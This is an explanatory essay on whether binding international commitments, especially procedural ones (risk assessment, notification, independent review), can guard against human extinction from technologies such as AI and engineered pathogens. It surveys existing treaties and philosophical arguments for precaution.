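# Binding international commitments against human extinction from technology, and the role of procedural precaution

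## Extinction-level risk from technology, and what makes a commitment binding

Extinction-level risk from technology is the possibility that something people build will kill every human being. Nuclear weapons made this a practical concern in the 1940s. Researchers have since raised the same concern about engineered pathogens, machines that copy themselves without limit, certain extreme physics experiments, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive work. International law covers some of these technologies individually, but no treaty addresses human extinction as such.

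Some proposals to fill that gap would have states ban a technology outright, or have its developers bind one another by a pact. Others would leave the technology lawful but first require an assessment of the danger, notice to the people it threatens, and independent review. Sceptics doubt that anyone should make binding commitments about a future nobody can foresee. To follow the dispute, readers need to know how severe a catastrophe is at issue and what makes a promise legally binding.

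### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

An extinction-level risk is one that could kill everyone, and an engineered pathogen is the clearest example. A natural pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less chance to spread. *Existential Risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2017) warns that biotechnology may let people design pathogens that avoid this trade-off. To cause extinction, such a pathogen would probably still have to be extremely infectious and either kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected.

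Existential risk includes both extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a catastrophe whose survivors could never rebuild society. An all-out nuclear war might be such a catastrophe. The Global Priorities Project cites a model in which 4,000 weapons cool the planet by about 8°C and stop food from growing for four or five years, with some people surviving in parts of Australia and New Zealand.

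Global catastrophic risks could cause serious worldwide harm that humanity may survive. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, set the threshold at the loss of a tenth of the world's population. A regional war with 100 nuclear weapons could qualify. In some models, it puts two billion people at risk of starvation, though the Global Priorities Project says this may be too pessimistic and thinks a war of that size is unlikely to cause extinction.

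Sources use "existential risk" differently, so it helps to check each one's definition. Lawyers at the University of Freiburg, for instance, reserve the term for the death of all human beings. The ethicist Peter Singer gives the usual reason for distinguishing the death of everyone from the death of nearly everyone in his Oman Observer column *Will we survive the next 100 years?* (2024). The difference in deaths is small, but many philosophers also count the vast number of people who would have lived later, and extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

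### Ord's one in six

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. He explained in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), that this is the chance that humanity goes extinct or passes a point of no return, such as an irrevocable collapse of civilisation. Other writers often mistakenly repeat it as the chance of extinction alone.

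Ord attributed nearly all of the risk to technology. He gave one in ten to unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values), one in thirty to engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each to nuclear war and climate change. He gave supervolcanoes one in 10,000, and asteroids and comets one in a million. Our species' survival for about 2,000 centuries supports the low figures for natural risks. If natural risk had been 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2000, or roughly two in a billion.

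There is no such record for a technology that is decades old or does not yet exist, so Ord relied on judgement for these. He reached his one-in-ten estimate for AI by multiplying a guessed 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a guessed 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had deliberately kept these subjective estimates separate from the scientific ones and did not expect the book's evidence to compel a reader to share them. The one-in-six estimate also assumes that people will respond to the danger. If they mostly keep ignoring it, his guess rises to one in three.

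Ord's figure for spending is just as rough. *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters* (Singer, Rakić and colleagues, 2025) reports it as less than 0.001% of world GDP, but the figure must depend heavily on what counts as spending on the problem. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Ord said that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream. He has suggested spending 1% of world GDP instead.

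Ord reassessed the main risks in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He concluded that climate risk had fallen, because the worst emission paths and the highest estimates of warming had both become less plausible, and that nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For pandemics and AI he saw large changes but no clear direction. He gave no new total and said that none of his rounded figures had changed that much. He took comfort that language models were not inherently agents, while granting that people would probably build agents out of them. Developers have since done so, and that reassurance is now weaker.

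### An appeal that binds nobody

A group of ethicists soon cited Ord's numbers in an urgent appeal to governments, which they decided to draft at the end of a conference in Budva, Montenegro, in May 2024. (Singer and colleagues date the meeting to May 2025, but the organiser, the Center for the Study of Bioethics, gives 30–31 May 2024, and Singer's column about it came out that August.) The signatories complained that governments do not treat risks to human survival with the urgency they deserve. They urged states to cooperate and called on affluent ones to invest "significant resources" in reducing the risk of extinction, but did not name a sum.

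A government that ignores the appeal breaks no law. Ignoring the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence in which AI experts and public figures declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, would break no law either. Such texts can shift opinion, and governments may choose to follow them. But the signatories were asking others to act, and a request from a third party does not create a legal duty.

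### How an undertaking comes to bind

A commitment is binding when breaking it is a legal wrong. Four routes lead there, and they reach different people.

A treaty is a written agreement between states. It binds only the states that consent to it, normally by ratification, and many treaties let a member leave after giving notice.

Customary law can bind states that have signed nothing. It forms when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it, and it then binds all states, with a narrow exception for any that persistently objected while the rule was forming. A treaty rule can also become custom. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its members from using chemical and biological weapons in war, and Rhodes and Kemp note that the ban now applies to every state, member or not. Custom also requires states to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to others from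 their territory, and international courts have developed this duty of due diligence in some detail.

Treaties and customary international law generally do not bind companies directly. Statutes, the laws a legislature makes for everyone within its jurisdiction, govern laboratories, AI developers and the people who work for them. A treaty aimed at private conduct therefore usually requires its member states to pass domestic laws. International law does hold individuals personally responsible for a few crimes, such as genocide, but building a dangerous machine is not one of them.

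Companies and individuals can also bind themselves by contract, an exchange of promises that a court will enforce. Contracts are the most accessible option for developers who don't want to wait for governments. However, a contract binds only those who sign it, and enforcing it requires somebody willing to sue.

Extinction poses an unusual problem for all of these. Courts mostly act after a breach, by ordering compensation or punishment, and after an extinction nobody would be left to claim or to pay. The commitment therefore has to be enforced beforehand, through licences, inspections and injunctions, or through penalties for the small breaches that come before a large one.

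Soft law consists of declarations, codes and pledges that state a norm without legal force. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, but no court could enforce it. Members of a binding treaty can also adopt soft law. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision against climate geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) that may affect biodiversity. Rhodes and Kemp describe the decision as something close to a moratorium, but it is non-binding, and the United States, one of the most likely developers of the technology, does not belong to the convention.

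### Precaution as substance and as procedure

Substantive precaution limits what people may do. For example, a government worried about experiments that make a virus more transmissible could forbid them or cap what any laboratory may attempt. Under procedural precaution, the government would instead set steps that must happen before and during the activity, and leave the outcome open. It could let a laboratory proceed only once it has assessed the risk, notified its neighbours and passed an independent review, with monitoring afterwards. The 2010 geoengineering decision combines the two approaches. It forbids the activity *until* there is an adequate scientific basis for it and appropriate consideration of the risks, so completing a procedure would lift the ban.

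The precautionary principle, which is a family of ideas more than a single rule, underlies both. Lawyers and philosophers often quote the version in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference on environment and development adopted in 1992. Principle 15 provides that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. States are to apply this approach widely, according to their capabilities.

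Principle 15 demands little. It removes one excuse for delay but forbids no activity. It concerns the environment and asks only for cost-effective measures, and the Declaration is soft law, although New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* reports that European Union law has since made applying the precautionary principle a statutory requirement. A stronger version came out of a 1998 conference at Wingspread, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed that precautionary measures *should* follow a threat of harm and that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. They also wanted an open and democratic process that includes the people an activity may affect and considers doing nothing as an option.

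Philosophers disagree about what kind of principle this is. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* the main readings fall into three groups.

- **A decision rule** picks out the action to take. The usual candidate is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.
- **A rule of evidence** concerns belief. It may give signs of danger more weight than signs of safety, or let a regulator act on weaker proof than a scientist would accept.
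- **A procedural requirement** concerns how people decide: who must show what, whom they must consult, which alternatives they must examine.

Critics of the evidential reading object that anyone who systematically discounts reassuring evidence will get a distorted picture of the world. Its defenders reply that scientists want the truth, while regulators mainly want to avoid harm and may reasonably tolerate more false alarms. The reference-book chapter *Practical Implications* argues that precaution matters more as a process for gathering a wider range of knowledge than as a decision rule.

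Rio's point about certainty matters more when the risk is extinction. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos was linked to lung disease, and by the time it came it was often too late to prevent severe damage, but it still helped people who lived later. Full proof that a technology can cause human extinction might come only with the extinction itself, in which case a rule that required such proof would never apply.

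### Which risks already have treaties

Rhodes and Kemp wrote their survey in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, and the 2024 edition reprints it. For each major hazard, they mapped the treaties, international organisations and expert networks, and identified the gaps. They found plenty of law on climate change and nuclear weapons, most of it weakly enforced, but almost none on geoengineering or catastrophic uses of AI. They also found that no central body had the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate a response.

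| Risk | Law and institutions in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties on prevention; international safeguards inspections | Arsenals still large enough for a nuclear winter; little preparation for the aftermath |
| Biological and chemical weapons | A convention against each | No verification for biological weapons |
| Pandemics | International Health Regulations; disease surveillance networks | Weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
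| Climate change | UN framework convention; Paris Agreement | No mechanism for tipping points or extreme warming |
| Solar geoengineering | A 1976 treaty on military uses only; non-binding decisions | No binding rules made for civilian research or deployment |
| Human-level or more capable AI | No direct international law; self-regulation and expert groups | Development itself |

The chemical and biological weapons conventions show that a binding treaty can still lack a way to check compliance. Both rely on a general-purpose criterion, which bans things by the purpose they serve and so covers inventions nobody had thought of when the treaties were drafted. On paper they are about equally strict. But the chemical convention has an organisation of around 500 staff, an annual budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections, while a support unit of three people served the biological one.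 The biological convention also has no verification system, so its members have no agreed way to check that others comply. Negotiations to add one failed in the early 2000s.

The survey has no entry for two of the technologies named at the outset, self-replicating machines and physics experiments. At best, both fall under "unknown risks", for which Rhodes and Kemp found no well-established arrangements. The worry about physics experiments dates back to the Manhattan Project. Wiblin and colleagues recount that some of its scientists feared the first bomb might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans. On AI, Rhodes and Kemp cite a 2017 count of 45 projects aiming at human-level systems, of which only 15 were directly involved in safety research.

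International law in this area has both gained and lost treaties since 2019. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026; Ord had pointed out two years earlier that the parties could not renew it again. The member states of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it does not address the lack of verification for biological weapons.

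Some laws now deal specifically with AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in the same year, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cover national defence. Several draft treaties to restrict ASI are circulating, but no treaty yet obliges any state not to build it.

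## The argument for giving the worst outcome priority

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave this argument its classic form in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984). He asked how people should act when their technology can ruin the whole future and nobody can forecast its effects. He concluded that they must never gamble with humanity's survival, however good the odds. Later writers replaced his metaphysics with decision theory, which made the argument more precise and easier to attack.

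### Jonas and the bad prognosis

Seven years before the book, Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, had pointed out that older systems of ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries. People could do only local harm, so a good person did not need to predict the distant future. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate and are often irreversible. Jonas thought this called for a new imperative. One version of it reads: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He addressed it to governments, because only collective action has effects on that scale.

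Jonas could not derive this duty from Kant, who told people to act only on principles they could will as universal law. This is a test of consistency, and a generation that chose a splendid present and no future would not contradict itself. Jonas instead rested the duty on a claim about value. Human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility, so morality would vanish with them. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) quotes his conclusion that the existence of mankind "comes first", whether or not humanity's record deserves it. Jonas admitted that the duty's ultimate grounding "can only be metaphysical".

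Forecasts about a new technology usually conflict, and Jonas would then have people act on the bad forecast, even if the good one has equally strong support. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) points out that he limited this to disasters with solid grounds behind them and excluded "mere fearful fantasies". He also wanted people to cultivate fear on behalf of their descendants, since they will not act on a danger they do not feel. A review in the Claremont Review of Books quotes his defence of alarmists, which is that the prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock them if nothing happens. That is fair, but it makes their record very hard to judge, because one would expect a century without disaster both if the warning worked and if it was wrong.

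Jonas accepted that nearly every action risks something that belongs to other people. He even allowed a statesman to risk a nation's future to avert a greater evil. He did not allow it for the sake of improvement, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He held that the "existence or essence of man as a whole", a phrase quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, must never be put at risk. Future people cannot consent to the risk, and humanity has no right to end itself, even if individuals have a right to end their own lives.

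People who reject Jonas's metaphysics can still share his aim. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in the process. On further-loss views, including Jonas's, the absence of humanity is an additional loss. Supporters of the two views disagree about a world in which everyone freely stops having children, but both condemn a technology that kills eight billion people. Torres holds an equivalence view and still favours measures to prevent extinction. They are likely to disagree about how much to sacrifice for such measures, since someone who counts trillions of future lives will accept much larger sacrifices to protect them.

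### Maximin and Gardiner's core principle

Maximin turns Jonas's priority into a rule that needs no probabilities. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the value of the outcome if someone chooses option *a* and the world is in state *s*. Maximin compares the options by their lowest values across all states and selects the option whose lowest value is highest. In symbols, it chooses *a* to maximize the minimum over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*).

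Maximin is absurd as a rule for everyday life. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that a New Yorker who followed it would have to turn down a far better job in Chicago if the job required flying there, because the plane might crash.

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made maximin famous among philosophers, agreed that it is usually a bad guide and listed the special conditions under which it makes sense. Stephen Gardiner built on that list in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He proposed that maximin is justified when all of the following hold:

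- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount heavily the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Rawls supplied the conditions on probabilities, gains and unacceptable outcomes, and Gardiner added the condition that the outcomes considered be realistic. If any of these conditions is not met, the core principle does not apply, though there may be other reasons for caution.

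Extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. Reliable probabilities are plausibly missing too. Ord, for example, got his one-in-ten figure for unaligned AI by multiplying two guesses. It is much harder to show that people care little about the gains. Developers of AI and biotechnology promise cures for common diseases, and patients with those diseases care a great deal about getting them. Whether an outcome is realistic is a matter of judgement, and Gardiner left open how much evidence it needs before it counts as realistic.

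The condition that the probabilities be unknown also looks odd, because a trustworthy estimate that some machine had a 5% chance of killing everyone would not seem to remove the reason for caution. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes an aversion to unknown probabilities from a policy of giving worse scenarios extra weight even when the probabilities are precise. She thinks the second is the better foundation for precaution. It can also be moderate, giving bad scenarios more weight without ignoring the others.

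Another objection is that no single rule captures what careful people do. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of separate navigational practices match intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. That seems right about ordinary prudence, but maximin could still be the correct rule for a few extreme cases.

### Bostrom's rule and the argument from ruin

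In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He rejected maximin because no option removes the risk of extinction entirely. A distant cosmic event might destroy the Earth tomorrow whatever anyone does, so every option has the same worst case. Applying maximin would then mean comparing how pleasant each option is if everyone is doomed, which would favour immediate enjoyment. Bostrom's rule uses probabilities, so it permits a dangerous project if abandoning it would be more dangerous. He offered it as a rule of thumb because humanity has other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe.

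The statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three co-authors took a different approach in 2014. They reserved precaution for *ruin*, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and that the system cannot recover from, and left local harms to ordinary risk management. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* gives the example of jumping off a two-storey building. A person may well survive one jump but will die if they keep doing it.

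If each exposure carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of survival is about 37% after a thousand exposures and less than 1% after five thousand. A society that evaluates each gamble separately might therefore accept every one and be almost certain to perish.

But ruin becomes certain only if the risk does not shrink quickly enough. Suppose existential risk is one in six this century, as Ord guessed, and halves every century after that. Humanity would then have about a 70% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The argument from ruin is therefore a strong case for reducing risk over time, but it does not show that every exposure to risk is wrong.

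Taleb, Read and their co-authors applied their principle to genetically modified crops, where it looks weakest. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* reports their view that the crops carry a clear risk of ruin, and welcomes a Philippine Supreme Court decision that relied on the precautionary principle to act against them. The court set that decision aside in 2016, ruling that the dispute was moot. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence the same year and found no substantiated sign that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Defenders of the argument reply that such studies cannot detect rare systemic disasters. That is true, but the same could be said of studies of almost any innovation, so the argument depends on which scenarios of ruin count as realistic.

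### One decision under four rules

Suppose a government can allow a powerful new technology, delay it for testing, or ban it. The numbers below are invented. A good future with the technology is worth 100, and a tolerable one without it is worth 60. X stands for extinction.

| | Technology is safe | Dangerous, and tests reveal it | Dangerous, and tests miss it | Safe, and the only defence against an outside threat |
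|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed probability | 90% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Develop now | 100 | X | X | 100 |
| Delay and test | 90 | 55 | X | 90 |
| Ban | 60 | 60 | 60 | X |

**Expected value** multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the row. The result depends on X, the value assigned to extinction. If X is 0, developing scores 91, delay about 86 and a ban about 59. Delay scores highest once X falls below −75, and a ban does once X falls below about −2,600. An equivalence theorist and a further-loss theorist could therefore agree on every probability here and still favor different policies.

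**Maximin** gives no verdict, because every row contains an X.

Under the core principle, the government should choose the ban if the outside threat is far-fetched, it distrusts the guessed probabilities, and it cares little about the gap between 60 and 100. When the outside threat is far-fetched, the last column can be ignored, and only the ban guarantees survival. If the threat is realistic, or if the gap stands for millions of lives, the core principle does not apply.

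**Bostrom's rule** ranks the options only by their chance of avoiding an X, which is 91% for developing, 98% for delay and 99% for the ban. But if the outside threat rises from 1% to 3% at the expense of the "safe" column, the ban drops to 97% and delay ranks first. So the choice depends on the chance that tests miss a fatal flaw and the chance of needing the technology to survive something else. Both chances are small, and nobody can measure either well.

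Better tests would also change the result. If they caught every danger, and the outside threat were far-fetched enough to leave out, the worst outcome would be 55 under delay and 60 under the ban, and few people would give up a useful technology for five points.

### Pascal's wager

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), Neil Manson attacks what he calls the catastrophe principle, which requires people to give up an activity if it might cause a catastrophe, however improbable. He compares it to Pascal's wager, which holds that any chance of infinite bliss makes it rational to try to believe in God. The familiar objection is that some other god might reward unbelievers or punish people who believe in Pascal's God, and an infinite prize makes that possibility just as weighty. The catastrophe principle has the same problem. Cuts in greenhouse emissions might conceivably cause a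 depression, which might bring militarists to power, who might start a nuclear war. The principle would then forbid both the emissions and the cuts.

Rendall replies that human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so its probability matters. In Pascal's wager the probabilities don't matter, because any positive probability multiplied by an infinite payoff is infinite. High emissions are much more likely to do permanent damage than emissions cuts are, and this difference is enough to favor cuts.

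Rendall also shows why it can be sensible to act on the less likely theory. In one example, one adviser puts the chance that your house will burn down this year at one in 10,000, and another puts it at one in 1,000. You think the first has a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. Full insurance costs $200 and is worth $500,000 to you if the house burns. Your overall estimate of the risk is 0.046%, so the policy is worth about $230 and buying it makes sense. Rendall reads Jonas as recommending this kind of bet. On this reading, Jonas's imperative is a standing rule that saves people from recalculating each time, and it should cover only a few dangers with a well-understood cause, such as thermonuclear war.

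This rescues the argument from Manson's objection but conflicts with Jonas's view, since he did not think protecting humanity's survival should depend on the price. A finite loss can also be so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) asks what would stop a society that takes existential risk seriously from spending all its money on reducing it. The mathematician Olle Häggström had answered that religious threats have much poorer evidence behind them than existential risks do. Munthe objects that any cut-off for weak evidence is arbitrary, and that existential risks were supposed to deserve attention *despite* weak evidence.

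Munthe makes two modest suggestions. The first is to look for an option that is good enough in absolute terms, and to treat further precaution as much harder to justify once such an option exists. He concedes that nobody has yet worked out what "good enough" means. The second is to decide in advance when an investigation will end, accepting that the date will be somewhat arbitrary. He slightly prefers the second, which is also more useful for a commitment among states because negotiators can agree on a stopping point without agreeing on a theory of value.

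### Coherence and the price of precaution

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Martin Peterson argued that no reasonable version of the principle can guide decisions about fatal outcomes. One of his proofs rests mainly on two assumptions. The first is the principle itself, interpreted to mean that between two options with equally bad fatal outcomes, the one less likely to produce its fatal outcome is always better. The second is that people can trade ordinary losses against fatal risks, so that for any worsening of ordinary prospects, some reduction in fatal risk exactly offsets it. Two options that balance exactly are equally good, but the principle ranks the one with the lower fatal risk strictly higher, so the assumptions contradict each other.

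Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson had misdescribed the principle and that his assumption about trade-offs was doubtful. Carter and Peterson grant that the principle has no standard interpretation as a decision rule, which makes it hard to refute every version at once. Still, the proof shows that defenders of the principle must choose whether to accept trade-offs. Refusing all of them means accepting any ordinary loss for the tiniest reduction in fatal risk, which leads back to Munthe's black hole. If trade-offs are accepted, extinction can have a very heavy weight, as Buchak's moderate version would allow, but not absolute priority. Gardiner's principle mostly avoids this choice because it applies only where people would lose little they care about.

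Cass Sunstein's more practical objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) is that precautions have risks too. A government that closes nuclear power stations may end up burning more coal, and one that holds back a new drug may let patients die. A strong precautionary principle therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing, and people who feel guided by it are usually ignoring some of the risks. Sunstein still proposed a narrower anti-catastrophe principle for the gravest risks, provided that regulators consider the risks of both acting and not acting.

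Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that precaution must be proportionate, which he breaks into two requirements. *Consistency* rules out any precaution that the same version of the principle would also condemn. If a remote chain of events is enough to justify banning a technology, an equally remote chain is enough to rule out the ban, so the standard of evidence has to rise until only one side meets it. *Efficiency* means preferring the less costly of two precautions that both meet the first requirement.

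Consistency deals well with Manson's depression-and-war story, since the evidence that emissions cause warming is far better than the evidence that cutting them causes nuclear war. But it gives no guidance when the evidence is equally good for dangers on both sides. Efficiency helps less because, as Munthe notes, it minimises the cost of a given level of safety without settling which level to aim for.

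### When the ban could be the catastrophe

A permanent ban on a technology is hardest to defend when the technology might also protect against another threat. Nuclear explosives, for example, have been proposed as a way to deflect asteroids. On Ord's figures this is a poor reason to keep arsenals, because he estimated the risk from nuclear war to be a thousand times the risk from asteroids and comets.

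AI is less clear-cut. Ord put the total existential risk this century at one in six, or about 17%, and the risk from unaligned AI at 10%, which leaves about 7% for everything else. So even if safe AI could remove every other existential risk, a perfectly enforced ban on AI would avoid more risk than it left in place. But the difference is small for such uncertain estimates, and it disappears if careful development could bring the risk from AI well below 10%. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes permanent stagnation, so under his rule a ban that froze human progress forever would be an outcome to avoid.

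Enforcement creates a second danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and imagines a black ball that by default devastates the civilisation that draws it. His example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a source of electricity. Ordinary policing could not cope with that. Survival might require surveillance thorough enough to stop almost any individual in time, and global governance able to overrule states. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could lead to global oppression. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed at a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

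The rules for avoiding the worst outcome differ in how they treat permanent tyranny. Maximin ranks extinction below tyranny if life under the tyranny is better than no life. Bostrom's rule counts both as catastrophes and compares only the probabilities. Jonas forbade gambling with the *essence* of humanity as well as its existence, and on a natural reading a regime that extinguished freedom forever would destroy that essence. If both options carry such a risk, his imperative forbids both.

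The tyranny objection is strong against a ban on something anyone could make at home, but much weaker when the technology needs large, conspicuous plants, because inspectors can watch a few buildings without watching everybody. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has inspectors, and they do not govern anyone. Bostrom's definition of devastation also includes disasters short of extinction, starting at harm as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. A world state would be a very large sacrifice for avoiding a disaster that most people would survive. A treaty to prevent extinction can therefore reduce the danger of tyranny by covering only what could kill everyone and giving its inspectors no power over anything else.

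### Vredenburgh on which decisions to group together

All of these rules compare options, so whoever applies them must decide what counts as one option. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, argues that for AI this decision can determine the verdict. She was responding to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had described several ways humanity might survive powerful AI, including a ban.

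Vredenburgh uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between *decisive* and *accumulative* risks. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden catastrophe that an agent with central control could cause, such as a nuclear war. An accumulative risk builds up as AI spreads through connected institutions and weakens them, until some shock makes them collapse. Her model for accumulative risk is a financial crisis. For years, banks ran down their reserves and borrowed from one another when they fell short, so small failures never prompted stricter rules, and the system eventually passed a tipping point.

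One version of the precautionary principle rejects policies that have a high enough chance of causing very serious harm. An AI system slightly better than the last adds hardly any risk and may improve public services or medicine, so the principle permits it and may even require it. The same reasoning applies to each later system. But if each release carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the combined chance over a thousand releases would be about 9.5%, and a policymaker who looked at the whole series would probably stop it. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, points out that the principle does not specify whether to assess each release or the whole series. She expects politicians to take the short view, as they have on climate change.

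She also doubts the alternative of waiting for an accident bad enough to turn the public against AI. A regulator who kept safety rules loose *in the hope* of such an accident would be using its victims as a means. Accumulative risks may also give no useful warning, because the system can absorb each shock until it suddenly fails. She suggests monitoring how fragile the whole system is, as central banks do when they stress-test commercial banks.

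Her objection holds against a regulator who considers applications one at a time. It has less force against Jonas, who had already noticed that technological effects accumulate and had concluded that a responsible agent must consider the whole series in each act. A binding commitment can put this into practice. If states agree in advance on a limit for an entire line of development, no developer can then plead that its own step was negligible. Vredenburgh's pessimism is still a reason to doubt that states will reach such an agreement.

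### Where the argument decides and where it shifts the burden

Worst-outcome reasoning can settle a decision when a credible mechanism leads from the activity to extinction, refraining carries no comparable danger, and people can do without the benefits. *Mirror bacteria* come close to meeting these conditions. They would be made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and nobody has built one. In 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Researchers can pursue most of the hoped-for medical uses with mirror-image molecules alone, so the world gives up very little by never making the bacteria, and the risk is not worth taking even if its precise probability is unknown.

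The argument applies less neatly to ASI, because experts dispute the mechanism, the promised benefits are large, and a permanent ban has dangers of its own. It better supports a delay, which keeps most of the benefits and gives people time to find the flaws, though waiting has drawbacks too. Worst-outcome reasoning alone is not enough to determine how long a delay should last.

In cases like this, it can still put the burden of proof on the developer, as participants at the Wingspread meeting wanted. The developer would have to show beforehand that the danger is remote or that going without the technology would be more dangerous. That burden means little unless someone else decides whether the developer has met it.

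## Procedural precaution as duties to assess, notify, consult and review

Some lawyers would make procedural precaution the main content of an international commitment. States would promise that nobody under their control goes ahead with a dangerous technology until certain steps are complete.

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that the danger should be investigated. A duty to investigate also applies to future systems, whereas a limit on today's machines may be pointless in five years. Breaches come to light early, because a court can establish whether a developer finished its assessment before starting work, before any harm is done. Brunnée's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* similarly argues that it is easier to prove that a polluting state skipped a procedure than that it caused harm, and that holding the state to the procedure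 can prompt it to correct what it is doing.

### Why the danger calls for each duty

In 2011 scientists engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread readily among ferrets. Supporters said this would help the world prepare for the same change happening in nature, while critics feared that the virus would escape or that someone malicious would copy it. A laboratory might now propose a riskier version of the experiment, with some chance of producing a virus that could kill everyone.

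Nobody can reliably estimate that chance, and carrying on regardless would amount to treating it as zero. The laboratory therefore has to investigate even if it has found no evidence of danger, since it may not have looked.

Nobody can reverse the release of a pathogen once it is spreading, so the investigation has to come before the first step that could go wrong. For a virus, that step is making it, perhaps years before anyone publishes or sells anything.

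The laboratory's staff also have careers, funding and rivals that give them reasons to want a particular answer, which can sway their judgement even if they are honest. Outside review helps, but only if the reviewers are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such project in ten is dangerous, and that an assessor catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones. A project that passes still has about a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If a second assessor of the same quality also passes it, and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But a second assessor who relies on the laboratory's own data and assumptions will tend to miss whatever the first one missed, so the chance stays close to 2.4%.

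Even a 0.5% risk of extinction is far too high, and some dangers will not show up in any test devised beforehand. Caution has to continue during the work, with small stages, monitoring for surprises, and someone who has the power to stop it.

An experiment like this also exposes people who have no say in it and may gain nothing from it. They have a claim at least to hear about it and to object. States usually owe notice to their neighbours, but here the risk extends to every state, so all of them are owed notice. It is less clear that each state should have a veto. With nearly 200 vetoes, one government could block a vaccine that everyone else wanted, perhaps to extract an unrelated favour. A workable procedure probably has to require only consultation, or leave the decision to a body that no single state can block.

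### Wilson's treaty

The lawyer Grant Wilson combined all these duties in a model treaty in his 2013 paper, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*. The treaty covers bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, and lets members add other technologies later. Wilson wanted every state to join, because otherwise dangerous work would move to the countries with the loosest rules. For example, an American physicist threatened to take his human cloning project to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

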